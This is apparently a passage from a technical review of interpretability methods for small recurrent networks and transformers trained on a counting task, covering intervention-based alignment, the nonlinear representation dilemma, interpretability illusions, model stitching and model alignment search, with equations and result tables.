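A network does not need two counters to hold this information. A clock is enough. If $T$ is the number of tokens since the start token, then $T = D + R + P$, because the trigger adds one step. Therefore

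$$D = \frac{T + C - P}{2}, \qquad R = \frac{T - C - P}{2}$$

A network could count up and down on one unit and keep a clock on another, without using the clock to decide when to stop. A linear mapping would still fit all four variables perfectly. If we use this mapping to swap $D$ and keep $R$, the counting unit receives the source's $D$ minus the target's $R$, and the network makes as many responses as Up-Up predicts. This is a realistic possibility, because Suzgun and colleagues' bracket-counting LSTMs had units that tracked the length of the sequence.

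An ideal linear network with $C$ and a clock $T$ is the same system as one with $D$ and $R$. An item raises $C$ and $T$ by 1, which is equivalent to raising $D$ by 1. A response lowers $C$ by 1 and raises $T$ by 1, which is equivalent to raising $R$ by 1. The two descriptions differ only in their choice of axes, so no intervention on the state can show which is right. We can prefer one only if we have a reason to treat some axes as special. Restricting the mapping to rotations gives perpendicular axes special status. This is reasonable if networks tend to store separate quantities at right angles, but that is an assumption about networks and not part of the test.

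### Fitting a single direction

Swapping fewer dimensions is another way to restrict the mapping. Grant and colleagues also fitted linear mappings that swap only one coordinate:

| Variable, one dimension swapped | GRU, Multi-Object | GRU, Same-Object | LSTM, Multi-Object | LSTM, Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.944 | 0.680 | 0.924 | 0.864 |
| Phase | 0.857 | 0.870 | 0.955 | 0.860 |
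| Demo Count | 0.758 | 0.507 | 0.912 | 0.775 |
| Resp Count | 0.834 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.900 |

In the Multi-Object GRUs, a single direction represents the Count almost as well as a larger subspace does. In the Same-Object GRUs, restricting the mapping to a single direction lowers the score for the Count from 0.991 to 0.680, so much of the Count's representation lies outside any single direction. This agrees with the plot, where the same step along the line can correspond to different changes in the Count, depending on the size of the set.

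The Resp Count's score of 0.890 in the Same-Object GRUs does not by itself show that these networks track responses. In about a quarter of the sampled pairs, both runs are still in the demonstration, where the Resp Count is 0, so the swap does not need to change anything. The corresponding share for the Count is only 0.08, so the two scores are not directly comparable. In the Multi-Object LSTMs, all four variables scored above 0.9, so even a one-dimensional swap does not single out one program.

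A plot of these coordinates can reveal errors that don't show up in the IIA. In a 20-unit Multi-Object LSTM, the fitted Count changes in even steps during the demonstration. At the trigger, where it should stay the same, it takes one more step, as if another item had arrived, and then goes back two steps at the first response. The interventions never took place at the trigger, so the fitting did not constrain the Count there. The fitted Phase also varies somewhat with the Count during the responses.

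### Codes that depend on magnitude

Linear mappings can also be too restrictive. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found GRUs whose memory no linear mapping could divide into its parts. They trained the GRUs to read one to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. GRUs with 48 units repeated 95 per cent of sequences without error, and those with 128 or more were almost perfect.

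One way to solve the task is to give each position its own subspace. But the smallest GRUs used the same directions for every position and stored each symbol at a different scale. In a simplified version, each position has 0.4 times the weight of the one before. If $e_a$, $e_b$ and $e_c$ are the vectors for three symbols, the network stores the sequence a, b, c as

$$h = e_a + 0.4\,e_b + 0.16\,e_c$$

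The strongest symbol is a, so the network outputs it first. It then receives a as its next input and subtracts $e_a$ from its state, which leaves b as the strongest. For the sequence a, b, a, the state is $1.16\,e_a + 0.4\,e_b$. The first and third symbols lie along the same direction, so no linear subspace contains one without the other.

To change the symbol at position $j$ from $x$ to $y$, Csordás and colleagues add the difference between the two symbols' vectors, scaled for that position:

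$$h' = h + s_j \circ (e_y - e_x), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

The symbol vectors and the scaling constants $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ were learned from interventions. The table compares this method with two linear swaps, one that assumes a subspace for each position and another that assumes one for each pair of neighbouring symbols.

| Type of swap | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
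|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Linear, neighbouring pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled by position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The networks' small size alone does not explain why the linear swaps failed. Csordás and colleagues also trained 64-unit GRUs that did not receive their own outputs as input while repeating the sequence. Without this feedback, a network cannot remove one symbol at a time. In these GRUs, the swap of neighbouring pairs reached 0.95.

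The behavior of the gates supports the same explanation. In a 64-unit GRU, all the gates that admit new input close gradually together as the sequence goes on, so later symbols enter more weakly. In a 1,024-unit GRU, different gates close sharply at different times, so the network stores each symbol in different units. Scaling by position also worked in the largest GRUs, with an accuracy of 0.94, even though a linear mapping could separate every position there. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is because the gates in the large GRUs also close in order, so the scaling can approximate their pattern closely enough for the swap to work, although it cannot reproduce arbitrarily sharp changes. Two different descriptions therefore fit the same network, as with Up-Down and Up-Up.

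These GRUs stored symbols rather than quantities. The closest parallel in counting is the oscillating network of Wiles and Elman, whose state moved closer to a fixed point with each item. The 128-unit matching networks don't require a similar explanation, since linear mappings already control their counts with an IIA of about 0.99. But the GRU result shows that a low score with a linear mapping is not enough to conclude that a network lacks a variable.

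### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Csordás and colleagues used a nonlinear method, but chose its form in advance to test a particular idea about the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, if the mapping can be any invertible function, it can perfectly map any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

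Two of the assumptions are particularly important. Input-injectivity means that different inputs always lead to different hidden states. Output-surjectivity means, roughly, that for any output, some hidden state makes the network produce it.

These assumptions are enough. If every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the state, compute the algorithm's variables and write them into separate coordinates. After a swap, the inverse mapping has to turn the new coordinates into a state that produces the output the algorithm predicts, and the second assumption ensures that such a state exists. The mapping then carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and respond to the final state. Requiring the mapping to be invertible does not prevent this, because an invertible function can rearrange states in arbitrarily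 complicated ways.

An exact Up-Down network does not meet the first assumption, because it reaches the same state after any two sequences that leave the same Count and Phase. In trained networks, these states are rarely identical. In the Multi-Object form, for example, a GRU's state may differ slightly depending on which of the 243 possible sequences of five items it has read. A linear mapping can use these differences only as a weighted sum, but an unrestricted mapping could identify the whole sequence from them.

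Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice by repeating Geiger and colleagues' experiments on a task in which a network compares two pairs of objects and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. With nonlinear mappings, the IIA exceeded 80 per cent even in untrained networks with random weights. In the original experiments, the first layer was easier to align than the others, but this difference disappeared with more powerful mappings.

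The results were similar for language models from the Pythia family, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Randomly initialised models reached an IIA of 100 per cent. The smallest trained models could also be aligned with an algorithm for the task, although they could not solve it.

A natural way to avoid this problem is to limit the mapping, and Sutter and colleagues agree that the problem does not arise with linear mappings. A linear mapping failed to fit Increment-Up well, which supports this. Grant, Han and colleagues also consider only linear mappings in their work on interventions. But linear mappings can still be too permissive, since one can fit both Up-Down and Up-Up, and they can be too restrictive, since one would not have revealed the magnitude code in the smallest GRUs. Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled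 way to decide how complex a mapping to accept in return for a higher IIA, so any choice depends on an assumption about how networks encode information.

A more practical check is to fit the same type of mapping to the untrained network. If the IIA is the same before and after training, it is not evidence of anything the network has learned. The Multi-Object GRUs pass this check with a rotation, because their IIA for the Count was close to zero early in training and rose with their accuracy. In the Pythia models, a complicated mapping could achieve alignment from the start, but simpler mappings became enough for a perfect IIA as training went on, which suggests that training made the relevant variables easier to read.

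The theorem also concerns only whether a mapping exists, not whether one could find it from 10,000 interventions and apply it to new ones. In the experiments, mappings found this way sometimes did work on new interventions, so testing on them is necessary but does not fully protect against an overly flexible mapping.

### When a swap creates an unnatural state

Even a linear mapping can produce the predicted behaviour through a route that the network does not normally use, as in the invented network with units $a$, $b$ and $c$. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that DAS can do this by combining a direction that has no effect on the output, like $b$, with a dormant direction, like $c$, which never varies when the network runs normally but would affect the output if it did.

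Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in a reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion was so broad that it included explanations most researchers would accept, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their mappings.

Grant, Han and colleagues take a position between the two. Any swap that changes a dormant direction creates an unnatural state, which they call divergent, but whether the divergence matters depends on what claim the researcher wants to make.

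It is harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural null space. For a function $\psi$ that computes the output from the hidden state, and a set of states $X$, they define this as

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\,v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for all } x \in X\,\}$$

They also give an example in which only the sign of a variable affects behaviour, but its size varies with a second variable. A swap can then leave the output unchanged even though it produces a pair of values that never normally occur together. The 20-unit LSTM's Phase could be such a case, because its fitted value varies with the Count during the responses. If only the sign of the Phase matters, swapping it between trials with different counts would create an unnatural state without changing the output.

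A harmful case needs only one layer. Suppose the layer computes

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

and the network's decision depends on the sign of $y$. In normal running $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, so they cancel out and the decision depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. The target is (1, 1, 1, 1), with $y = 1$, and the source is (3, 3, −1, −1), with $y = -1$. Swapping only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and $y$ becomes −1. The decision changes to the source's, which seems to confirm that $h_2$ carries it, although $h_2$ never affects the decision in normal running.

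A swap can also appear to work in one context and fail in another. In another example from the same study, a swapped state produces the expected class until a separate context value exceeds 0.75, and then the output changes to a third class. Without the swap, no context value below 1 causes that change. Grant, Han and colleagues therefore recommend reporting any divergence outside the null space and testing swaps in several contexts, although nobody can test them all.

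Linear mappings can create states like these in counting networks. Suppose a network stores $D$ and $R$, and the mapping swaps $C$ while keeping $R$. If the target has made 15 of 16 responses and the source has a Count of 18, the swap sets $D$ to 33, a value that a network trained on sets of up to 20 has never held. The mapping can avoid this by swapping $D$ and $R$ together, but the IIA alone does not show which swap the mapping makes.

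### Keeping swapped states close to natural ones

As a partial remedy, Grant, Han and colleagues propose the extra loss term that they tried on a language model, which Grant had introduced for exchanging activity between networks. For each intervention, they collect natural states that have the values the swapped state should have, such as a Count of 5 and a Phase of 1, and average them to obtain $h_{CL}$. The term lowers the distance and the angle between this average and the swapped state $\hat h$:

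$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h_{CL}}{\lVert \hat h\rVert\,\lVert h_{CL}\rVert}$$

A weight $\epsilon$ sets how much this term counts relative to the usual loss on the network's behaviour. In a later version, the term compares only the parts of the two states that carry the chosen variables.

They tested the later version on artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. A small network sorted these states into ten classes. They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the least average movement needed to turn one set of points into another. When they fitted the mapping only to behaviour, this distance was 0.032 along the meaningful dimensions and the IIA was 0.997. When they used only the new term, the distance fell to 0.007 and the IIA was 0.9988.

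The second IIA is also a more independent test because the fitting did not use the network's behaviour. The fitting still used the hypothesis, which is needed to decide which natural states to average.

Smaller divergence was also associated with better transfer. Grant, Han and colleagues fitted mappings on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. The new term did better than the behavioural loss in this test. Across 30 fits, divergence explained 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the new classes. The effect was modest, as IIA was about 0.034 lower for each 0.1 increase in divergence.

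The term reduces both harmful and harmless divergence, and Grant, Han and colleagues note that a small divergence can still activate a hidden route. The term also might not distinguish Up-Down from Up-Up. In a network that stores $D$ and $R$, swapping either $C$ or $D$ often produces a pair of counts that occurs naturally, so both mappings could have low divergence and a high IIA.

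## Transferring number states from one network to another

Two GRUs that differ only in their random seed can both solve the matching task, and interventions can control the count in each. However, the two counts will lie along different directions of the hidden state. Researchers can test whether the networks still store the count in the same format by comparing distances between states within each network, feeding one network's activity into the other, or exchanging activity in both directions.

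### Comparing distances between states

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) never compares a state of one network with a state of the other. A researcher runs both networks on the same sequences, picks $N$ moments, and calculates how far apart each network's own states are at every pair of moments:

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two states, so $d_{ij}$ is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular. The RSA score is the correlation between the two networks' lists of distances. Rotating a network's hidden states or multiplying them by a constant does not change the score. Grant ran 15 sequences for each quantity from 1 to 20, drew 1,000 states at random, used Spearman's correlation, and averaged the score over ten draws.

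Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities instead of distances. If $K$ and $L$ are the two networks' $N \times N$ matrices of cosines, then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KHKH)\,\operatorname{tr}(LHLH)}}, \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{N}J$$

Here $J$ is a matrix of ones, and $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Multiplying by $H$ on both sides removes the average of every row and column, so CKA is 1 when the two matrices are proportional after this centring. Grant also standardised each unit before taking the cosines.

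In an invented example, two networks represent the counts 1, 2 and 3 as states in a plane. The states lie at angles of 0, 20 and 60 degrees in network A, and at 0, 40 and 60 degrees in network B.

| Pair of counts | Distance in network A | Distance in network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.060 | 0.234 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.234 | 0.060 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Spearman's correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, is 0.50. Pearson's correlation, which uses their sizes, is 0.69. CKA, calculated from the same cosines without standardising, is 0.85. Both networks arrange the counts in the same order along the same arc, so the scores fall below 1 only because the spacing differs. The scores don't measure whether either network uses the angle to determine when to stop.

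A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that one network can use another's activity. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) used a linear map, fitted beforehand, to translate activity between two independently trained language models. High similarity between the models did not make the translated activity usable. *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026), which studies communication between language models through their internal activity, describes a preregistered test by Cardenas Piepereit. Transfer worked for only one of three pairs of models, although all three had comparable similarity scores.

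### Model stitching

Model stitching tests usability directly. A researcher takes the activity of a sender network, transforms it with a learned matrix $W$, and puts the result in place of the receiver's activity:

$$\hat h_2 = W h_1$$

Gradient descent fits $W$ to produce the right behaviour while both networks stay frozen. For example, if the sender has read five items, the receiver should make five responses after the trigger, regardless of what the receiver itself has read. Transfer in the other direction needs a new matrix.

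Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to connect halves of image-recognition networks, according to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024). Later studies found that networks trained on the same task under different settings could be stitched together with little loss of accuracy. Some researchers took this as evidence that all successful networks learn similar representations.

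### Model alignment search

Model alignment search (MAS) gives each network its own matrix, which translates its hidden state into coordinates that both networks share. The matrix $M_i$ for network $i$ is a rotation combined with a change of scale. A chosen block of the shared coordinates carries the information to exchange, and $D$ selects that block. A transfer from network $i$ to network $j$ is then

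$$h_j^{v} = M_j^{-1}\big((I-D)\,M_j h_j^{\text{trg}} + D\,M_i h_i^{\text{src}}\big)$$

If $i$ and $j$ are the same network, this is an ordinary DAS intervention.

Suppose network 1 stores the Count in unit 1 and adds 0.5 for each item, while network 2 stores it in unit 2 and subtracts 0.1 for each item. $M_1$ doubles the state of network 1, and $M_2$ rotates the state of network 2 by 90 degrees and multiplies it by 10, so the shared coordinate equals the Count in both networks. To transfer a Count of 5, MAS reads 2.5 from network 1, converts it to 5, and writes −0.5 to unit 2 of network 2. Unit 1 of network 2, which could hold the Phase, keeps its value.

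The researcher decides what the block should carry. If the block carries only the Count, the target network should keep its own Phase. If it carries everything that affects behaviour, the target should continue as the source would have.

Grant fitted the matrices to pairs of networks using 10,000 interventions and tested them on other interventions. Each update averaged the loss over four directions of transfer, from each network to the other and from each network to itself. The reported score is the IIA of the worst direction, so success in one direction cannot make up for failure in another.

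Comparing ten networks takes ten matrices if each network has its own. Stitching takes 90, one for each ordered pair, or 45 if every stitch is invertible. Grant aligned only two networks at a time, so the experiments do not show whether a single set of matrices would work for many networks at once.

### Why swaps within each network matter

Swapping activity within a network is necessary even when the aim is to compare it with another, because exchanges between networks can succeed in both directions without involving the activity that either network uses to count.

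This example uses two copies of the invented network, which has a counting unit $a$, an idle copy of the count on $b$ and a unit $c$ that is normally 0. We change both copies so that if $c$ ever rises above 0, the network moves the value of $c$ into $a$ before doing anything else. A mapping could pair $b$ in each network with $c$ in the other. The table shows what happens when network 2 has a count of 3 and receives a count of 7.

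| State of network 2 | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| After receiving 7 from network 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| After receiving 7 from another run of network 2 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The exchange between networks gives the right behaviour because the 7 is copied to $c$ and then moves into $a$. The exchange also works from network 2 to network 1, and for every source count above 0. The swap within network 2 fails because it copies only $b$ and $c$, leaving the count on $a$ at 3. Including this failure in the loss pushes gradient descent away from this mapping and towards one that includes $a$.

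Swaps within each network therefore force the shared block to contain activity that carries the count when the network runs normally and can also control behaviour. They do not rule out every hidden route, because DAS can find such routes within a single network too.

### GRUs trained from different seeds

When Grant applied MAS to GRUs that had learned the Multi-Object task from different seeds, behaviour transferred almost completely. This held for both the hidden state and the input embeddings, the learned vectors that represent tokens as input to the recurrent cell. However, the RSA score for the embeddings was low compared with that for the hidden states. When Grant replaced Spearman's correlation with Pearson's, the RSA scores rose almost to the maximum.

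The small number of distinct tokens can explain much of this gap. Without the end token, the task has six tokens: the start token, three kinds of item, the trigger and the response. The 1,000 sampled embeddings therefore contain only six different vectors, and about 28 per cent of the pairs consist of two identical vectors, with a distance of 0 between them.

If the six vectors pointed in random directions in 128 dimensions, all distances between different tokens would be close to 1, and their order would be random. Two such networks would have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.63, because ranking turns tiny differences between distances into large differences in rank. Their Pearson correlation would be about 0.97, because it depends mainly on the contrast between distances of 0 and distances near 1. Trained embeddings are not random, so these numbers only show how the gap can arise.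 Grant similarly attributes the gap in part to how Spearman's correlation handles matrices with different relative extremes.

The low RSA score thus partly reflects the choice of correlation, and it is weak evidence that distance-based methods miss a similarity that interventions can find. The embeddings are also an easy test for MAS. Grant swapped activity only at item and response tokens, and the kind of item doesn't affect the answer, so the mapping has to match little more than the difference between an item and a response. Transferring hidden states is a more informative test because those states have to carry the count.

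A shared block of only four dimensions was enough for MAS, and its IIA was similar to that of DAS within a single network. Moving the count to a network with a different seed therefore cost little accuracy beyond what the intervention itself costs. Because the block is so small, Grant could also use a cheaper version that fits only the directions to exchange:

$$h_j^{v} = h_j^{\text{trg}} + Q_j\big(Q_i^\top h_i^{\text{src}} - Q_j^\top h_j^{\text{trg}}\big)$$

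The columns of $Q_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, one for each exchanged dimension. The formula removes the target's coordinates and adds the source's. For a GRU with 128 units and four exchanged dimensions, $Q_i$ has 512 entries instead of the 16,384 of a full matrix. This version did about as well as the full rotation. It also transferred embeddings with an IIA above 0.99 between GRUs and LSTMs trained on the same task.

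### Why a stitch needs fewer dimensions

Stitching performed almost perfectly with a rank-two matrix, which can pass on only two independent numbers. This does not necessarily mean that stitching finds a simpler shared code, because MAS imposes constraints that stitching does not.

One of them concerns the sender. In the coordinates $z_i = M_i h_i$, a stitch becomes

$$z_2 = M_2 W M_1^{-1} z_1 = X z_1$$

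If the Count is the first coordinate, the receiver gets

$$z_{2,1} = X_{11} z_{1,1} + X_{12} z_{1,2} + X_{13} z_{1,3} + \dots$$

The other terms may include the sender's behavioural null space. If the sender has an idle copy of the count on unit $b$, a stitch could read the count from $b$ alone and transfer it perfectly. MAS requires $z_{2,1} = z_{1,1}$, and its exchanges in the opposite direction have to control the sender through the same coordinate. They would fail if that coordinate were the idle unit $b$.

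A stitch also overwrites the receiver's entire hidden state, so it needs only one working state for each combination of Count and Phase. These states can lie in a plane outside the receiver's normal activity. MAS replaces only part of the target's state, so the transferred block has to work with many different values of the rest. The block must also cover every direction that encodes the target's old count, or part of that count will remain. If the count follows a curve in the hidden state, or lies at an oblique angle to the phase, a rotation may need several dimensions to remove it. This could explain why MAS needed about four dimensions for information that two numbers can express.

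The comparison is also uneven because Grant reports the worst direction for MAS but only the trained direction for stitching.

A stitch with no limit on its rank would be an even weaker test of format. The 42 states of the matching task can all be linearly independent in a 128-dimensional hidden state. If they are, and activity varies little around each one, some matrix $W$ can map them to any 42 receiver states, even if the two networks arrange their counts in unrelated ways. A rank-two stitch must map all the states into a plane while preserving the differences that matter, so its success is better evidence that the arrangements are similar.

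### Criticisms of stitching

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained small image-recognition networks of 16 designs on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They stitched every ordered pair of networks, from every block of layers in the sender to every block in the receiver. A late layer of the sender worked well with almost any earlier layer of the receiver, although they had expected each layer to match only one or a few layers at a similar depth. The matrix of accuracies therefore had a large triangle of high values instead of a diagonal. Networks with random weights mostly gave low accuracy, so the stitches were not powerful enough to solve the task themselves.

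Hernandez and colleagues consider two explanations. A stitch may only have to pass on the image's class, which late layers still contain. Or it may "hack" the receiver by producing an unrealistic state that still leads to the right answer. To test for hacking, they fitted other stitches to reproduce the receiver's normal activity and compared the results. The stitches fitted to behaviour usually produced states further from normal, but by less than the hacking hypothesis predicted, and the test was inconclusive.

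Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they knew used different information. They trained some networks to classify images by the shape of a digit and others by the colour of the background. On images where colour and digit always went together, a stitch from a colour network to a shape network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

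To rule out leaked information about shape, they then used plain patches of colour with no digit. They also replaced the sender with "clustered noise", made by choosing a random vector for each class and scattering points around it. Both could be stitched to trained networks.

| Sender | Receiver | Best stitched accuracy | Receiver's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | Grey digits | 100% | 99.0% |
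| Clustered noise | ImageNet photographs | 100% | 76.1% |
| Photographs in ten classes | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Photographs with altered textures | ImageNet photographs | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The last row shows that some stitches fail. Clustered noise also failed at the two earliest points of the ImageNet network, where accuracy was below 5 per cent. Smith and colleagues think stitching works mainly when the sender's states form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters stand for. In support of this, accuracy fell when they increased the scatter within the noise clusters.

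They also stitched a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that the correct label for an image of a 7 was 8. This worked especially well in the later layers, although the network has to represent a 7 and an 8 differently. Stitching could also raise accuracy in both directions between two networks, so a gain does not show that the sending network has the better representation.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the failure to the fact that ordinary stitches don't test invariances, the changes in the input that a network ignores. These include changes in colour for a shape network and changes in shape for a colour network. It proposes testing compatibility backwards as well as forwards. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* examines stitches fitted to match the receiver's activity directly and finds them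 a good compromise between comparing structure and comparing behaviour.

### Which criticisms also apply to MAS

Hernandez and colleagues found that late layers could stand in for early ones, but generally not the reverse. Most of these one-way matches would disappear if one reported the worst direction, as Grant does. Clustered noise could not pass MAS either, because it produces no behaviour that an exchange could change.

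The objection that two networks may rely on different information also applies here. MAS compares two networks' states, not the inputs that led to them. If one GRU counted items and another counted steps since the start token, they could still exchange counts without error as long as there were no blank tokens among the items, because the two counts would be equal. Successful transfer between seeds therefore shows that two networks can use each other's count, but not that they computed it from the same features of the input.

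MAS can also draw on idle activity. Suppose network 1 uses $n$ as its count and keeps an idle copy of $n^2$, while network 2 uses $n^2$ and keeps an idle copy of $n$. If a mapping pairs the used unit of each network with the idle unit of the other, all four kinds of exchange work even though the networks rely on different quantities. This pairing requires more than one shared dimension. Grant lists incomplete removal of non-functional activity as a limitation of MAS and tries to reduce it by finding small blocks, but even four dimensions leave some room for such pairings.

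Both methods also risk hacking, because exchanges between networks may produce the unnatural states that Grant, Han and colleagues found after interventions within one network. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* notes that a state translated from another model lies much further from the state it replaces than substitutes from the same model usually do. MAS reduces this risk by including swaps within each network, which tie the shared block to values that each network produces itself.

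A low score is ambiguous for both methods. Smith and colleagues point out that a failed stitch may mean that no suitable mapping exists or that the fitting did not find it. The same is true of MAS, so a failed comparison is more convincing if the same procedure succeeds on networks that should match, such as two with the same design but different random seeds.

### When one network can only be recorded

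Neuroscientists can often record brain activity that they cannot alter precisely. For such cases, Grant devised CLMAS, a variant of MAS that adds the counterfactual latent loss, the term that keeps swapped states close to natural ones. The researcher can change the state of one network, called the accessible network, and observe the result, but can only record the other.

For exchanges into the accessible network, the researcher can still compute a behavioural loss. The researcher cannot observe what a new state would do in the recorded network, so for exchanges into that network CLMAS relies on the added loss term, which needs only recorded states to compare with the new one. But the researcher must know the relevant variables at every recorded moment.

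Grant tested CLMAS on two Multi-Object GRUs, treating one as inaccessible during fitting and intervening on it only afterwards to evaluate the mapping. The comparison included an ordinary stitch and a "latent stitch", a rotation fitted without any behavioural loss to map the accessible network's states to the inaccessible network's recorded states. CLMAS recovered more of full MAS's accuracy on the inaccessible network than either stitch. It also did best on the accessible network.

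The ordinary stitch's poor transfer is unsurprising. It was fitted to control the accessible network, which did not require preserving the details that the other network needs. But CLMAS still depends on a final test by intervention. With a real brain, a researcher could fit the mapping from recordings and save stimulation for that test. Grant accepts that without such a test, the method cannot isolate the activity that affects behaviour.

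### How far the transfer results reach

The networks are small, the tasks are simple, and the comparisons cover only a few seeds. Grant describes the comparisons as a proof of principle, and they all come from a single researcher. *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* cites MAS as the closest precedent for causal transfer between separately trained networks, but citing the method does not replicate the results. Grant has also applied MAS to versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on toxic or non-toxic text, and reports that the method can reveal misalignment between models.

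Two networks with a perfect MAS score can still differ, because the fitted matrices remove any difference in units, direction and overall scale. Scale can matter in practice. If one network's state moves by 0.01 per item and another's by 1, the same amount of noise will disturb the first network's count far more, even though a scaled rotation can match the two codes exactly.

Differences in spacing are harder for the mapping to remove. Suppose one network represents the count by $n$ and another by $1 - 0.95^n$, whose steps shrink like those of a simple GRU unit. If a single shared coordinate matches the two codes at 0 and 20, a count of 10 in the second network becomes 12.5 in the first, and the receiver would make two or three responses too many. With more shared dimensions, a mapping could use other activity to correct the spacing, so a high score is more informative about format when the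 shared block is small.

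## Recurrent networks and transformers trained on the same numerical data

A recurrent network passes everything it knows about a sequence through one hidden state. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token it has read and can consult all of them again at each step. In each attention layer, the current position $t$ computes a query vector $q_t$ and compares it with a key vector $k_i$ from every position up to its own. The comparison gives each position a strength $s_i$. The layer then averages the positions' value vectors $v_i$, weighted by strength, and adds the result to the current position's vector:

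$$a_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} s_i v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} s_i}, \qquad s_i = e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}$$

Because a transformer can still access earlier tokens, it can compute how many responses are due without a count from the previous step.

Grant and colleagues trained transformers with two attention layers on the matching task. Some used rotary position encodings (RoPE), which make attention strengths depend on the distance between tokens. Others had no position encodings (NoPE), so their first layer treats identical tokens the same regardless of position.

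### Replacing a transformer's state

If one of these transformers carried a running count from step to step, the count would have to be in the first layer's output, because positions exchange information only in the first layer's attention and then in the second's. Grant and colleagues therefore paused RoPE transformers at a response token, replaced the entire first-layer output at that position with one from another sequence, and let the networks continue.

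Replacing a GRU's whole hidden state with one from another sequence makes the network continue as it did in that other sequence. The transformers kept their original behaviour in 96.4 per cent of trials, and transformers trained with blank tokens among the items did so in 94.9 per cent.

This rules out a count that passes only through the latest position, but not a number stored elsewhere. For example, the first layer could record the size of the set at the trigger, and the second layer could read it from there at every response. Grant and colleagues made these swaps only at response tokens, so the swaps would not have disturbed such a record.

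They also used DAS to look for Up-Down's Count in the first layer's output and for the Input Value in the token embeddings that feed the first layer's attention. The Input Value comes from a third program, which gives each item a value of 1 and each response a value of −1, and adds up all the values again at every step. The program ends the sequence when the sum is 0 after the trigger.

If a sequence has three items and an intervention changes one item's value to −1, the sum at the trigger is 1 instead of 3, so the network should make one response. The table shows the IIA for each variable with a rotation as the mapping.

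| Variable | NoPE, Multi-Object | RoPE, Multi-Object | NoPE, column labelled Same-Object | RoPE, column labelled Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.111 | 0.127 | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Input Value | 0.882 | 0.800 | 0.982 | 0.935 |

The scores for the Count are barely above the 0.08 expected from a swap with no effect. For the Input Value, a swap with no effect would score about 0.50, because the source and target are both items or both responses in about half of the pairs. If all the swaps that should have left the behaviour unchanged did so, a score of 0.800 means that about 60 per cent of the remaining swaps changed it as they should have, and a score of 0.935 means that about 87 per cent did.

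The paper's table assigns the 0.935 result to the Same-Object form, but its text assigns it to the Multi-Object form with blank tokens. The text is probably right, because the table gives a NoPE result (0.982) for the Same-Object form when it should have none. Grant and colleagues report that every NoPE transformer fell below 99 per cent accuracy on that form, and that they excluded networks below that level from the DAS analysis.

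Grant and colleagues use the difference between 0.800 and 0.935 as evidence that the RoPE transformers partly relied on position. Without blank tokens, the trigger for a set of $n$ items is at position $n+1$ and the last response is at position $2n+1$, counting the start token as position 0. A network could stop once the trigger is $n$ steps behind it, without giving each token a value. Blank tokens break this link between distance and quantity, so training with them more strongly favors adding up the items.

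A high score for the Input Value would not by itself distinguish a transformer from a recurrent network, because replacing an item's embedding with a response's embedding before a GRU reads it should also lower the GRU's count by 2. The evidence that the transformers recompute the answer is the high score together with the failure to transfer a count.

### Stopping without a count

Grant and colleagues worked out how a single NoPE layer can solve a simplified version of the Single-Object form, in which there is no start token or trigger. For a response query, every item has the same strength and value, and so does every response. If an item contributes 1 to the top of the attention formula and a response contributes −1, and both have a strength of 1, then after $n$ items and $m$ responses the output is

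$$a = \frac{n-m}{n+m}$$

This is 0 exactly when the network should end the sequence. They tested this account by adding the contribution of an extra response to the formula's numerator and denominator, or by taking one away using an item's contribution. The end token moved as predicted in every trial.

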